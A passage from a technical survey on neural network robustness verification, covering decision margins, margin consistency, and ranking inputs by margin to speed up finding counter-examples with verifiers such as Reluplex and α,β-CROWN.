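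The distance estimate can also fail completely. Let the logits be $y_1=0.5$ and $y_2=10\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.1)$. At $x=0$ the ReLU is inactive, so the slope is zero and the estimated distance is infinite, although the boundary is at $x=0.15$. Elsayed and colleagues add a small constant to the denominator to keep the calculation stable, but the estimate would still be far too large. The uncorrected margin of 0.5 is the better warning here. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) describes the same difficulty in training, where increasing the margin does not necessarily move the boundary away if the network varies rapidly near it.

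*Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning* (2019) reports a test with 200 inputs on ReLU networks of 938, 13,623 and about 6.4 million parameters. The test followed the gradient from each input and recorded where the output reached zero. The linear prediction was typically accurate even for the smallest network and improved with size. However, the conditions were favourable because the networks had only ten input dimensions and the test points lay between the decision boundaries of two classifiers, so most of them were probably already close to a boundary.

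A more cautious correction uses the steepest slope anywhere in the ball. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) introduces the CLEVER score, which samples gradients at many points around the input and extrapolates to the maximum slope using extreme value theory, the statistics of largest observations. In the last example, samples beyond $x=0.1$ would include the steep part, which the gradient at $x=0$ does not reflect. The result is still an estimate because sampling can miss the steepest point. It also needs many gradients per input, while the simple correction needs one per rival.

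### When the two rankings agree

Someone who only wants to sort inputs doesn't need the margin to equal the boundary distance, or even to be proportional to it. The order just has to be the same. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, call a network margin-consistent if for any two inputs

$$d(x_1)\le d(x_2)\iff M(x_1)\le M(x_2).$$

They prove that a network is margin-consistent if and only if, for every finite set of inputs and every radius $\delta$, there is a threshold $\lambda$ such that the inputs with $M(x)\le\lambda$ are exactly those with $d(x)\le\delta$.

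First suppose the network is margin-consistent, and let $\lambda$ be the margin of the non-robust input farthest from the boundary. Every other non-robust input is at least as close to the boundary, so its margin is at most $\lambda$, and every robust input is farther away, so its margin is larger than $\lambda$. Conversely, suppose the network is not margin-consistent, so some input $x_2$ is closer to the boundary than $x_1$ but has at least as large a margin. Set $\delta=d(x_2)$. Then $x_2$ is non-robust and $x_1$ is robust, but any threshold high enough to include $x_2$ also includes $x_1$.

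The two-neuron network is an example of this. At $\delta=0.2$, a threshold must be at least 1 to include $x=0.1$, and it then also includes $x=-1$. The conflict exists only for $0.1 \le \delta < 1$, because both inputs are robust at smaller radii and neither is at larger ones. A network can therefore violate margin consistency for many pairs of inputs and still allow a good ordering at the one radius the user cares about.

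A small Lipschitz constant does not make a network margin-consistent. Ngnawé and colleagues point out that it only limits the margin to at most $L\,d(x)$, and an input far from the boundary may have a margin well below that limit. One sufficient condition for margin consistency is that the gap between the logits grows at the same rate everywhere. Brau and colleagues describe two-class networks, called signed distance classifiers, that are designed to make this rate exactly 1. Where the rate is 1, the margin equals the Euclidean distance to the boundary.

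For ordinary architectures, Ngnawé and colleagues propose a looser explanation. They divide the network into its last layer, which is linear, and the earlier layers, which turn the image into a vector of features. In feature space, the boundary between classes $i$ and $j$ is flat, and the distance to it is the logit difference divided by the size of $w_i-w_j$, where $w_i$ and $w_j$ are the classes' weight vectors. If all pairs of weight vectors are equally far apart, the margin is proportional to the distance in feature space. For the margin to also track distance in input space, the earlier layers must roughly preserve distances, up to a common factor, in the directions that lead to the boundary. In their measurements, input distances correlated with feature distances, and feature distances with margins, which is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it.

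### Tests on robustly trained networks

Ngnawé and colleagues tested 19 CIFAR-10 networks and 13 CIFAR-100 networks, all trained to withstand adversarial attacks. They ranked inputs by margin and by distance to the decision boundary, and measured agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of input pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The correlation ranged from 0.28 to 0.85, and all but two networks reached at least 0.68. If ties are ignored, the two rankings agreed on the order of 64% of pairs for the lowest-scoring network and 92.5% for the highest.

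They then used the margin to detect images that are not robust at a radius of 8/255. The table shows the two weakest networks, the next weakest, and the best one for each dataset, under Ngnawé and colleagues' labels. The last column gives the share of robust images wrongly flagged at a threshold high enough to catch 95% of the non-robust ones.

| Network | Dataset | Kendall correlation | AUROC | Robust images flagged |
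|---|---|---|---|---|
| DI0 | CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 0.675 | 82.6% |
| XU80 | CIFAR-10 | 0.43 | 0.833 | 83.4% |
| MR0 | CIFAR-10 | 0.68 | 0.930 | 29.8% |
| AD10 | CIFAR-10 | 0.82 | 0.979 | 13.3% |
| RA11 | CIFAR-100 | 0.85 | 0.980 | 12.4% |

Robust accuracy does not indicate which networks are suitable. XU80 has a weak correlation despite having one of the highest robust accuracies in the group, at 63.9%, while a CIFAR-100 network with a robust accuracy of only 19.0% has a correlation of 0.83. Both networks with weak correlations were trained with methods that directly increase the boundary distance. Such training might move the boundary without adjusting the logits to match, but two networks are too few to tell.

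When Ngnawé and colleagues replaced the margin with the exact distance in feature space, the correlation rose only from 0.28 to 0.32 for DI0 and from 0.43 to 0.45 for XU80, so the last layer explains little of the margin's weakness. They also trained a small five-layer network to predict the boundary distance from the features, using 5,000 training images whose distances they had estimated beforehand. This "pseudo-margin" raised the correlation from 0.28 to 0.57 for DI0 and from 0.43 to 0.62 for XU80, and the AUROC for DI0 from 0.675 to 0.885. The features of both networks thus contained information about the boundary distance that the margin does not capture. For someone looking for counter-examples, the method takes considerable computation, since estimating the 5,000 distances already means attacking 5,000 images. It could be worthwhile only if many more inputs remain to be tested.

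These experiments provide limited evidence about verification, partly because the distances come from FAB, an attack that looks for the nearest counter-example, rather than from a complete verifier, which would struggle with networks of this size. The distances are therefore upper bounds, so some images counted as robust may not be. The error is probably small on average. The share of correctly classified images with an estimated distance above 8/255 differed from the robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, by an average of 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100.

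The radius also made the task relatively easy. The published accuracies imply that, on all 32 networks, at least 24% of test images were correctly classified but not robust, so even random choice would find a counter-example within about four tries. Ngnawé and colleagues examined two networks more closely and found that detection remained good at other radii, but they note that the two groups become very unequal in size below 2/255. The correlation also averages over all pairs, whereas a search for counter-examples depends mainly on the few inputs with the smallest margins.

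Ngnawé and colleagues left out networks with ordinary training because, at the usual radii, an attack succeeds on practically every image, leaving almost no robust images to separate from the vulnerable ones. The small, conventionally trained MNIST networks on which Bosman and colleagues measured critical radii are robust around some images and not around others, but the CIFAR results do not necessarily apply to them. The results also do not necessarily apply to randomly generated inputs, because Ngnawé and colleagues used only test images and left inputs from other distributions to future work. They also suspect that very long training could weaken the relationship between decision margin and distance to the boundary, as it tends to pull the features of all images in a class towards a single point.

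The results extended to a larger dataset and another norm. On five robustly trained ImageNet networks, tested with 1,000 images at 4/255, the correlation was between 0.63 and 0.78. On ten CIFAR-10 networks trained for robustness in Euclidean distance, it was between 0.66 and 0.80.

Later work has mostly used the margin for training. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, adopts the definition of boundary distance from Ngnawé and colleagues and discusses it alongside training methods that enforce a margin proportional to a Lipschitz constant. Asante and colleagues discuss a 2025 method by Ye and colleagues that uses the margin to choose which training images to attack, a decision much like choosing which inputs to verify. Asante and colleagues object that the margin ignores the image's neighbourhood, and instead rank images by how much the logits change, relative to the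 change in the pixels, under a random alteration such as flipping or cropping. When they attacked only 20% to 30% of the images in each training step, their networks matched or exceeded the robust accuracy of competing methods.

This is only indirect evidence against the margin, because a good training image does not necessarily have a counter-example nearby. Their score estimates the slope but leaves out the margin, so it cannot distinguish a steep region near a boundary from one far away. Flipping an image also moves it well outside a ball of radius 8/255 around the original.

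### Comparing margins between networks

A margin has no fixed unit. Multiplying all weights and constants of the last layer by ten makes every margin ten times larger, but it changes no class and moves no boundary. The ranking of images by margin within the network stays the same, but comparing margins with another network becomes meaningless. Trained networks differ in margin scale even when nobody rescales them. At 8/255, the threshold that catches 95% of the non-robust images ranged from 1.20 to 11.04 across the CIFAR-10 networks of Ngnawé and colleagues. An image with a margin of 5 would look safe on the network with the lowest threshold and doubtful on the one with the highest.

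Distances measured in hidden layers have a similar problem. Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, note that one can multiply the weights of one ReLU layer by a constant and divide those of the next layer by the same constant. This changes distances measured between the two layers without changing how the network classifies any input. They correct for this by dividing each distance by the overall spread of the values in the layer where it is measured.

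For logits, one remedy is to divide the margin by another gap between logits. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) gives the formula of the difference-of-logits ratio, a loss used in attacks. Without its minus sign, and with the predicted class in place of the true one, it is

$$\frac{z_{(1)}-z_{(2)}}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}\ge z_{(2)}\ge z_{(3)}$ are the three largest logits. Rescaling all logits cancels out. However, the denominator varies from input to input, so the ratio can also change the order within a single network, and it contains no information about the slope. The slope-corrected margin is the more natural choice for comparisons. Rescaling affects its numerator and denominator equally, and the result is a distance in input units, such as steps of pixel brightness.

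### Logits or probabilities

Classification software often reports probabilities instead of logits. The usual conversion, softmax, assigns class $i$ the probability $p_i=e^{z_i}/\sum_k e^{z_k}$. With two classes, the gap between the probabilities grows with the gap between the logits, so the two gaps rank inputs in the same order. With more classes, the rankings can differ because the sum in the denominator includes every class.

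Logit margins and probability gaps can rank inputs differently. Suppose a ten-class network gives one input logits of 1 and 0 for the two leading classes and −10 for the other eight, and gives a second input a logit of 1.5 for the leading class and 0 for the other nine. The first input is more fragile by logit margin, with 1 against 1.5. But the gap between the two largest probabilities is 0.46 for the first input and only 0.26 for the second, where the other nine classes share most of the probability, so a ranking by probability gap would start with the second input.

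The ranking by probability also depends on the scale of the logits. Multiplying all logits in the example by ten makes the gap in probability smaller for the first input than for the second, which reverses their order without moving any boundary. Dividing all logits by a constant, a common way to make probabilities more realistic, can also change the ranking by highest probability when there are more than two classes, although Kalita and Singh state that it does not. Rescaling never changes the order of the logit margins, so the logit margin is the safer default for sorting inputs within one network.

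## Ranking and generating inputs by margin

Computing a decision margin takes one run of the network, so a user can measure thousands of candidates in less time than one difficult check takes. Feng and colleagues use margins to generate initial inputs for Reluplex. Later studies either use margins to sort existing images or rank inputs by signals that take more computation.

### Generating inputs below a threshold

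Margins have no fixed unit, so a method that looks for small ones first has to establish what counts as small on the network at hand. Feng and colleagues do this by sampling:

1. Draw 1,000 random inputs, compute their margins, and take the smallest as the threshold.
2. Draw further random inputs one at a time. The first with a margin below the threshold becomes the initial input of the next check.
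3. After too many failed draws, multiply the threshold by 1.1 and continue.

The threshold is strict, since a new random input has a 1 in 1,001 chance of having a smaller margin than all 1,000 earlier ones. About one time in ten, the smallest of the 1,000 margins is, by chance, so low that fewer than one new input in 10,000 falls below it. Loosening the threshold keeps the search from stalling in such cases. In one experiment, Feng and colleagues allowed 1,000 failed draws before each increase in the threshold. The smallest of 2,000 random margins is as likely to be in the first thousand as in the second, so with this limit the search for the first initial input loosens the threshold about half the time. Seven increases nearly double the threshold.

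Feng and colleagues compared this threshold, the smallest margin, with a milder one, the mean margin minus one standard deviation. They picked two ACAS Xu networks at random, computed both thresholds from 100 random inputs instead of 1,000, and searched until they had 100 counter-examples. This took 101 checks on one network and 107 on the other with the stricter threshold, and 107 and 119 with the milder one. The stricter threshold reduced the total time by 20% on one network (from 18,172 to 14,620 seconds) and by 29% on the other (from 29,870 to 21,079 seconds). Both thresholds therefore work, and using a threshold matters more than its exact value.

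The milder rule can fail when margins vary widely, because their standard deviation can exceed their mean and make the threshold negative. No input's margin can then fall below the threshold, and multiplying it by 1.1 only lowers it further. The comparison did not reveal this flaw. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the strict rule needs many draws, so it may lose its advantage when each random input takes long to generate. For images, they suggest applying the threshold to existing pictures instead.

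### Random and margin-based choice with Reluplex

The main experiment of Feng and colleagues used three randomly selected ACAS Xu networks at five radii from 0.01 to 0.1. It also used three MNIST networks with 200 ReLU nodes each and a test accuracy of about 98%, at radii of 2, 6 and 12, presumably in steps on the 0–255 pixel scale. For every combination of network and radius, Reluplex ran for 24 hours on random initial inputs and for another 24 hours on inputs with small margins. On ACAS Xu, Feng and colleagues also measured how long each approach took to find 50 counter-examples. They ran everything three times and averaged the results. (They repeated both approaches with a greedy search before each check, which is a separate method.)

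The time limit was 20 minutes per check for ACAS Xu and 60 minutes for MNIST, but it seems to have applied to each rival class separately. With a limit of one hour for a whole check, Reluplex would have completed at least 24 MNIST checks in 24 hours, but with random inputs it completed only two to nine. A limit of one hour for each of the nine rival classes would explain this, since a single check could then take up to nine hours.

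On ACAS Xu, an average of 23.73% of checks ended in SAT with random inputs and 91.90% with small-margin inputs. Across the fifteen combinations, Reluplex found a total of 181 counter-examples in 24-hour runs with random inputs and 2,118 with small-margin inputs. Finding 50 counter-examples was 4.2 to 62.7 times faster with small-margin inputs, with a median speed-up of about 8.5 times. The table shows the smallest and largest radius for each network.

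| ACAS Xu network | Radius | Checks for 50 counter-examples, random | Checks, small margin | Hours, random | Hours, small margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 348 | 58 | 39.6 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 107 | 55 | 84.6 | 15.9 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 1,472 | 52 | 203.9 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 350 | 81 | 404.2 | 49.8 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 296 | 52 | 42.7 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 115 | 55 | 100.6 | 24.1 |

The margin helped most on network 2 at the smallest radius, where only about one random input in 29 led to a counter-example. At larger radii, random inputs succeed more often, so there is less room to improve on them. The small-margin inputs also did worse at those radii. On network 2, their share of SAT answers in the 24-hour runs fell from 95% at a radius of 0.01 to 59% at 0.1. Time-outs probably caused the drop, because an input with a counter-example within 0.01 also has one within 0.1.

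The contrast was even greater on MNIST. On the first network at radius 2, Reluplex found no counter-examples in 6 checks of random inputs and 91 in 94 checks of small-margin inputs. Over all nine combinations of network and radius, it found 1 counter-example in 40 checks of random inputs and 463 in 511 checks of small-margin inputs. Feng and colleagues attribute the failures with random inputs to the 784 input variables, which make the solver slow. Most of these checks presumably ran out of time, so they do not show that the networks were robust around those inputs.

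These speed-ups are now mainly of historical interest. They were measured with Reluplex on networks with 200 or 300 ReLU nodes, and current verifiers handle networks with thousands. Many current verifiers also begin each check with an adversarial attack, so they would probably find most of the easy counter-examples within seconds. The difference in the share of SAT answers is likely to stay relevant longer than the time savings, because whether a ball contains a counter-example does not depend on the verifier.

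### Small margins and adversarial attacks

Attacks that use no verifier also succeeded more often on inputs with small margins. Feng and colleagues ran four attacks on the MNIST networks, each on 1,000 random inputs and 1,000 inputs chosen by margin. The table gives the success rates for two of them, FGSM with repeated steps and DeepFool. DeepFool replaces the network with a linear approximation around the current input and moves the input towards the nearest estimated boundary.

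| Attack | Random inputs | Small-margin inputs |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 6 steps of 0.01 | 7.06% | 58.50% |
| FGSM, 10 steps of 0.02 | 92.22% | 93.34% |
| DeepFool, 1 step | 5.47% | 56.10% |
| DeepFool, 2 steps | 40.33% | 91.73% |
| DeepFool, 3 steps | 90.28% | 93.35% |

The success rate was 3.2 times higher with small margins on average over all settings, but almost all of this gain came from weak attacks. An attack that already succeeds on nine inputs in ten can improve little with a better choice of input. The other two attacks never exceeded 71% on random inputs, and choosing inputs by margin raised their success rate in every setting.

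### Sorting images to find the most robust network

In *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, König (2025) instead uses margins to find which of several trained networks has the highest robust accuracy, without verifying every network on every image. König, Hoos and van Rijn (2024) first published the method in *Accelerating Adversarially Robust Model Selection for Deep Neural Networks via Racing*.

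The method combines racing with sorting. Every network starts with a score of zero. At each step, the verifier checks each remaining network on one more image and adds a point if the answer is UNSAT. Counter-examples, misclassified images and unsolved checks add no points. Only the networks with the highest score stay in the race. Sorting gives each network its own order of images, starting with the one on which its decision margin is smallest.

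Without sorting, such a race can easily eliminate the best network. A network that is robust on 60 of 100 images has a 40% chance of failing on a randomly chosen first image, and that failure eliminates it if any competitor gets a point.

Sorting reduces this risk. Suppose the margin perfectly sorted each network's non-robust images to the front of its list. If network A is robust on 60 of 100 images and network B on 50, A would fail on its first 40 images and B on its first 50. Neither would score until step 41, when A would get a point and B would drop out. With perfect sorting and no time-outs, the race would always select the most robust network. Real margins sort imperfectly, so this is not guaranteed in practice, but the example shows why sorting can make the race more reliable as well as faster.

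König tested the method on 31 MNIST and 27 CIFAR-10 networks with a wide range of designs and training methods, using the first 100 test images of each dataset. The verifier VeriNet checked the MNIST networks at a radius of 0.04, and α,β-CROWN checked the CIFAR-10 networks at 0.008, about 2/255. Each check was limited to one hour. Racing with sorting found the most robust network in each group and reduced the total running time as follows.

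| Networks | Every network on every image | Racing with sorting | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 MNIST | 1,380.93 hours | 12.83 hours | 108-fold |
| 27 CIFAR-10 | 558.44 hours | 13.18 hours | 42-fold |

Most of the saving comes from skipping checks on networks that have already dropped out, so these are not speed-ups in finding counter-examples. Someone examining a single network would not get this saving.

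Sorting helped the race in different ways on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the race eliminated networks after far fewer steps with sorting than without. Even the unsorted race found a network that was robust on all 100 images, because several such networks existed and they never fall behind in any order. On CIFAR-10, sorting sped up the eliminations much less, but it improved the choice of network. König repeated the unsorted race with 200 random image orders and reports that it always ended with a network that was not the most robust. König plots the running times of the unsorted race but does not state them, so the 108-fold and 42-fold speed-ups cannot be divided precisely between racing and sorting.

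F-Race, an existing racing algorithm, also did worse on CIFAR-10. It drops a network only when a statistical test shows that the network is behind, so it keeps weak networks for longer. It can still end with the wrong network if the difference is too small for the test to detect.

### Margins of SAT and UNSAT cases

König used the same runs to compare the margins of images with and without counter-examples, on larger networks and with better verifiers than those of Feng and colleagues. After rescaling the margins within each network, König found that SAT cases tended to have smaller margins than UNSAT cases in both groups. The difference was significant at the 5% level in a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. With around 3,000 checks per group, even a small difference can be significant, so significance alone does not show how well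 the margin separates SAT from UNSAT cases.

Some SAT cases had margins near the top of the range. König traced them to 12 of the 31 MNIST networks and 15 of the 27 CIFAR-10 networks, which were not robust on any image, so even their images with the largest margins were SAT cases. These cases do not count against sorting by margin, because on these networks the verifier would find a counter-example on the first image in any order, if it finished in time. When König excluded these networks, the difference between SAT and UNSAT margins grew.

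However, only 12 of the CIFAR-10 networks had robust images at this radius. The order of the images could make a difference only on those networks, which limits what the experiment can show.

### Ranking inputs by the expected cost of an attack

Attackers also have to choose which inputs to try first. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (Suya, Chi and colleagues, 2019) considers an attacker who can submit inputs to a network and see the resulting class probabilities, but cannot look inside it. Each query takes time and risks detection, so the attacker wants to find a certain number of adversarial examples from a pool of images, called seeds, with as few queries as possible. Suya and colleagues use the term "seed prioritisation" for choosing which seed to attack first.

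One of their signals is practically the decision margin. For an image of class $y$ they compute

$$\max\Big(0,\ \log p_y-\max_{j\ne y}\log p_j\Big),$$

where $p_j$ is the probability of class $j$. Softmax divides every class by the same sum, which cancels out in the difference of logarithms. What remains is $z_y-\max_{j\neq y}z_j$, the logit margin, whenever the network classifies the image correctly.

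Suya and colleagues ranked 1,000 images this way before attacking an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. The table shows how many queries the attack used with this ranking, with a random order, and with the best possible order, which nobody could know in advance.

| Adversarial examples found | Best possible order | Margin order | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34 | 1,070 | 25,005 |
| 20 | 119 | 1,170 | 51,325 |
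| 50 | 581 | 1,765 | 130,284 |
| 100 | 2,002 | 3,502 | 261,883 |

About 1,000 of the queries in the margin column presumably went into measuring each image's margin once. The first ten attacks would then have taken about 70 queries, roughly twice the minimum. Someone verifying their own network can measure margins with very little computation, so for them the comparison is even more favourable than it looks from the totals.

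The same approach worked less well on an ordinarily trained ImageNet network. The attacker wanted a particular wrong class, so images were ranked by the gap to that class instead of the runner-up. With 100 images, the first success took 32,490 queries in ranked order and 22,178 in random order, while ten successes took 257,594 in ranked order and 421,365 in random order. Suya and colleagues suspect that the network had fitted natural images so closely that its scores did not indicate how hard they were to attack. The two experiments differ in dataset, training and type of attack, so they do not show which difference made the ranking less effective.

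Another signal requires local models, which are networks for the same task that the attacker already has. The attacker runs PGD on these models and submits the resulting images to the target network, since adversarial examples often carry over from one network to another. Suya and colleagues first try the images that fool the most local models, breaking ties by the fewest PGD steps. On the same CIFAR-10 target, with three ordinarily trained local models, ten successes took an average of 20.4 queries in this order and 100.8 in random order. Ranking by the gap between the two highest scores on the local models, which requires no attack, showed no significant difference from ranking by PGD steps.

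Images that survive this first attempt go on to a longer attack, which tries the ones with the smallest margin first. Suya and colleagues report that their complete strategy needs 20.4 queries to find ten adversarial examples, compared with 24,054 for a random order that finishes the long attack on each image before starting the next. Most of this saving comes from trying the short attack on every image first, which reduces the number to 100.8 even in random order. Ranking the images then reduces it by a further factor of about five.

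### Ranking inputs by the chance of a misclassification

Test input prioritisation methods order inputs in similar ways but are used to find a different kind of failure. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (2026) describes the aim as using limited time and labels to find inputs that make a network err. An error cannot be seen until someone labels the test image, so images likely to cause errors should come first.

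*DeepGini* (2019), an early method of this kind, scores an input by

$$\xi=1-\sum_i p_i^2.$$

The DeepGini score is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. With two classes it equals $2p_1(1-p_1)$, which ranks inputs in the same order as the decision margin. With more classes the two orders can differ. The two ten-class inputs compared earlier, with logit margins of 1 and 1.5, have scores of about 0.39 and 0.84, so DeepGini would start with the input that has the larger logit margin.

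A good order for finding errors may not be good for finding counter-examples, because a network can be locally robust at an image it misclassifies and have a counter-example near one it classifies correctly. *A Noise-Sensitivity-Analysis-Based Test Prioritization Technique for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) is closer to the verification problem because it ranks images by their sensitivity to noise to choose which ones to turn into adversarial examples.

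### Verifying similar inputs together

Ordering the inputs changes which check comes first but not how much work each check takes. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) presents BaVerLy, a complete verifier that reduces this work by checking several balls at once. BaVerLy looks for images of the same class that activate similar sets of ReLU nodes.

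BaVerLy analyses each ball separately through the early layers and joins them at a later one, where images of the same class have become more alike. Enclosing two balls in one larger box at the input would not work. The closest pair of MNIST test images differs by 0.33 in some pixel, far more than the usual radii, so the box would contain many images that belong to neither ball. If the joint check succeeds, the network is robust on every ball in the group. If it fails, the solver identifies one suspicious ball, which BaVerLy checks separately while the rest of the group continues. BaVerLy also learns the best group size during the run.

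On sets of 100 images from one class, BaVerLy was on average 2.3 times as fast as MIPVerify, the verifier it builds on. The largest speed-up was 4.1 times, on an MNIST network where the time fell from 24 hours to 6. On the first 100 test images, which include all classes, BaVerLy was 1.4 to 2.6 times as fast. When Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen joined the balls at the input instead, the verifier proved robustness for at most two images in ten hours, whereas the normal version settled all 98 correctly classified images of that set in 1.36 hours.

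Verifying balls in groups saves time when most of the balls in a group are robust, which was true of almost every set in the experiment. The method is therefore better suited to measuring robust accuracy than to finding counter-examples early. For MNIST images of the digit 3, the balls that BaVerLy had to check separately tended to have smaller decision margins than those it verified in a group, and at least half of the balls checked separately were not robust. A verifier could serve both goals by checking small-margin inputs individually first and then grouping the rest, but Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen did not try this.

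Other recent methods reuse parts of a proof. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, present FastCert, which decides at which layers to store reusable pieces of proof (templates) and uses none if they are unlikely to help. It was on average 1.3 times as fast as an earlier template method. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) covers one initial input with several radii. If a combination of active and inactive nodes is impossible in a large ball, it is also impossible in every smaller ball around the same input, so the verifier need not rule it out again. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) orders the verifiers instead of the inputs, starting with the fastest and using a slower one only if the proof fails. All three methods could process inputs in margin order without modification.

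### Learning to predict difficult checks

A trained model could combine the margin with other information. *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification* (Kaulen, König and Hoos, 2025) trains random forests, which average the votes of many decision trees, to predict which checks will time out. Every ten seconds, the model makes a new prediction from the verifier's state, and the check is stopped if the model's confidence that it will exceed the 600-second limit is at least 99%. Across three verifiers and up to eleven benchmarks, this reduced running time by 64% on average and hardly changed the number of checks solved. On one CIFAR-10 benchmark, α,β-CROWN took 2.5 hours instead of 51.7 and solved 192 checks instead of 193.

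The decision margin was one of the features, and its usefulness depended on the verifier. It added little for α,β-CROWN, where the margin left after a failed adversarial attack was more informative, probably because it shows how close the attack came to changing the class. The original margin mattered more for VeriNet, which Kaulen and colleagues attribute to that verifier's weaker attack. This suggests that the original margin is less useful once an attack has run.

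Kaulen and colleagues also tried to predict the running time itself from the first ten seconds of each check. For α,β-CROWN, the rank correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.95 and 0.93 on two small MNIST networks and between 0.59 and 0.76 on eight other benchmarks. It was −0.37 on the remaining benchmark, where only one check was solved after the first ten seconds. They consider these predictions too unreliable for practical use. They also excluded every check that finished within ten seconds from the evaluation, and those checks probably include many of the easiest counter-examples.

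### An untested comparison

These studies compare margin order with random order, or measure how much the margin adds to a prediction. None of them runs a current verifier on the same inputs in three orders: by margin, by slope-corrected margin, and by a ranking learned from earlier checks. The components for such a comparison exist, including the slope correction of Elsayed and colleagues and the slope-based score of Asante and colleagues. Kaulen and colleagues also suggest that their features could be used to predict whether a check will end in SAT.

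A useful comparison would have to include inputs whose counter-examples a quick attack misses. When a quick attack can find the counter-examples, a verifier that starts with one finds them almost immediately, so a better ranking can save little more than the time spent on inputs without counter-examples.

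## Searching for a counter-example before exact verification

After choosing an initial input, the user can run a pre-analysis before the verifier. This is a quick search for a counter-example in the ball around that input, and it takes less computation than verification. It runs the network on a limited number of points. If the network puts one of them in a different class than the initial input, the check ends with SAT. A SAT answer is easy to confirm, so a crude search does not make it less reliable.

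A failed search does not prove robustness, because a counter-example may lie between the points that were tried. The verifier still has to examine the whole ball, so the search only adds to the total running time. This always happens when the ball contains no counter-example. Eager falsification is also meant to produce an early SAT answer, but it works by reordering the verifier's own work.

### A greedy search guided by the margin

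Feng and colleagues insert a greedy search between the threshold sampling that generates an initial input and the Reluplex check. The user sets a largest step $L_{\max}$ and a smallest step $L_{\min}$, and the search proceeds as follows:

1. Start at the initial input with a step of $L_{\max}/2$.
2. Create new candidates by changing each coordinate of the current input by the step.
3. Run the network on each candidate. If one is a counter-example, report it and stop.
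4. If a candidate has a smaller decision margin than the current input, make it the current input.
5. If no candidate had a smaller margin, halve the step. Hand over to the verifier once the step is smaller than $L_{\min}$, and otherwise return to the second step.

The search needs only the network's outputs, not its gradients. Suppose a network has two inputs and two classes, and the original class's score exceeds the other's by $1-6x_1-6x_2$. The initial input is $(0,0)$, the radius is 0.1 and the step is 0.05. Moving to $(0.05,0)$ reduces the margin from 1 to 0.7, and moving to $(0.1,0)$ and then $(0.1,0.05)$ reduces it to 0.4 and then 0.1. At $(0.1,0.1)$ the margin is −0.2, so the class has changed and the search has found a counter-example.

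The published pseudocode does not check that candidates stay within the original ball. In the example, the search could instead move from $(0.1,0)$ to $(0.15,0)$, where the lead is also 0.1, and then to $(0.2,0)$, where the class changes. That point is twice the radius from the initial input, so it is not a counter-example for this check. An implementation has to discard such candidates or move them back into the ball.

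Two other details of the pseudocode could mislead a reader. When the search gives up, it returns "UNSAT", although it has only failed to find a counter-example. According to the accompanying text, the verifier then takes over. The pseudocode also uses a flag to record whether any candidate had a smaller margin, but never resets it between rounds. If implemented literally, the search would stop halving its step after the first successful move, and could then run forever at a point where no candidate is better. The experiments did finish, so the actual program presumably resets the flag.

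Even a correct implementation can get stuck near a counter-example. If the lead is $1-12\min(x_1,x_2)$, which a small ReLU network can compute, no change to a single coordinate reduces it at $(0,0)$. The search therefore keeps halving its step until it stops, although $(0.1,0.1)$ is again a counter-example. PGD can get past this point because it follows the gradient even when a step doesn't reduce the lead. It raises one coordinate first, which leaves the lead unchanged, and then the other, which lowers it.

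Changing one coordinate at a time is also slow for images. If the search tries both directions along each coordinate, each round takes ten runs of an ACAS Xu network but 1,568 runs of an MNIST network. A gradient gives the direction for all 784 pixels at once. So the greedy search is best suited to networks with few inputs, or to images so close to a boundary that changing a few pixels is enough to cross it.

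### The search with random and chosen inputs

In the 24-hour experiments described earlier, Feng and colleagues ran Reluplex with and without the greedy search on both random and small-margin inputs. The table shows the results for the first ACAS Xu network at a radius of 0.01, averaged over three runs.

| Initial inputs | Greedy search | Checks | Counter-examples | Found by the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
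| Random | no | 244 | 38 | – |
| Random | yes | 259 | 37 | 21 |
| Small margin | no | 361 | 320 | – |
| Small margin | yes | 512 | 441 | 198 |

The search raised the number of counter-examples found by 121, or 38%, when the starting inputs had small margins. It made practically no difference with random inputs, since few of them had a counter-example.

The search found 198 counter-examples, but the total rose by only 121 because Reluplex found 243, compared with 320 when it worked alone. Reluplex would therefore probably have found some of the search's counter-examples anyway, only more slowly. The search helped by saving time, which allowed 512 checks in a day instead of 361. The share of checks that ended in SAT hardly changed, at 86% with the search and 89% without it.

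The search helped more where Reluplex performed poorly. On the second network at a radius of 0.1, Reluplex alone found only 23 counter-examples around small-margin inputs, and many of its checks probably ran out of time. Adding the search raised the total to 202, of which the search found 169. The share of SAT answers rose from 59% to 93%.

The totals over all combinations of network and radius follow the same pattern.

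| Networks | Random | Random with search | Small margin | Small margin with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, 15 combinations | 181 | 192 | 2,118 | 5,150 |
| MNIST, 9 combinations | 1 | 3 | 463 | 935 |

With small-margin inputs, the search found 67% of the counter-examples on ACAS Xu and 55% on MNIST. Finding 50 counter-examples on ACAS Xu was 4.2 to 62.7 times faster with small-margin inputs alone than with random inputs and no search. Adding the search increased the speedup to between 9.8 and 194.2 times.

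These experiments compare the greedy search only with no search, so they do not show whether it is better than PGD, which needs gradients but was already available in 2018.

### Attacks and sampling as a first stage

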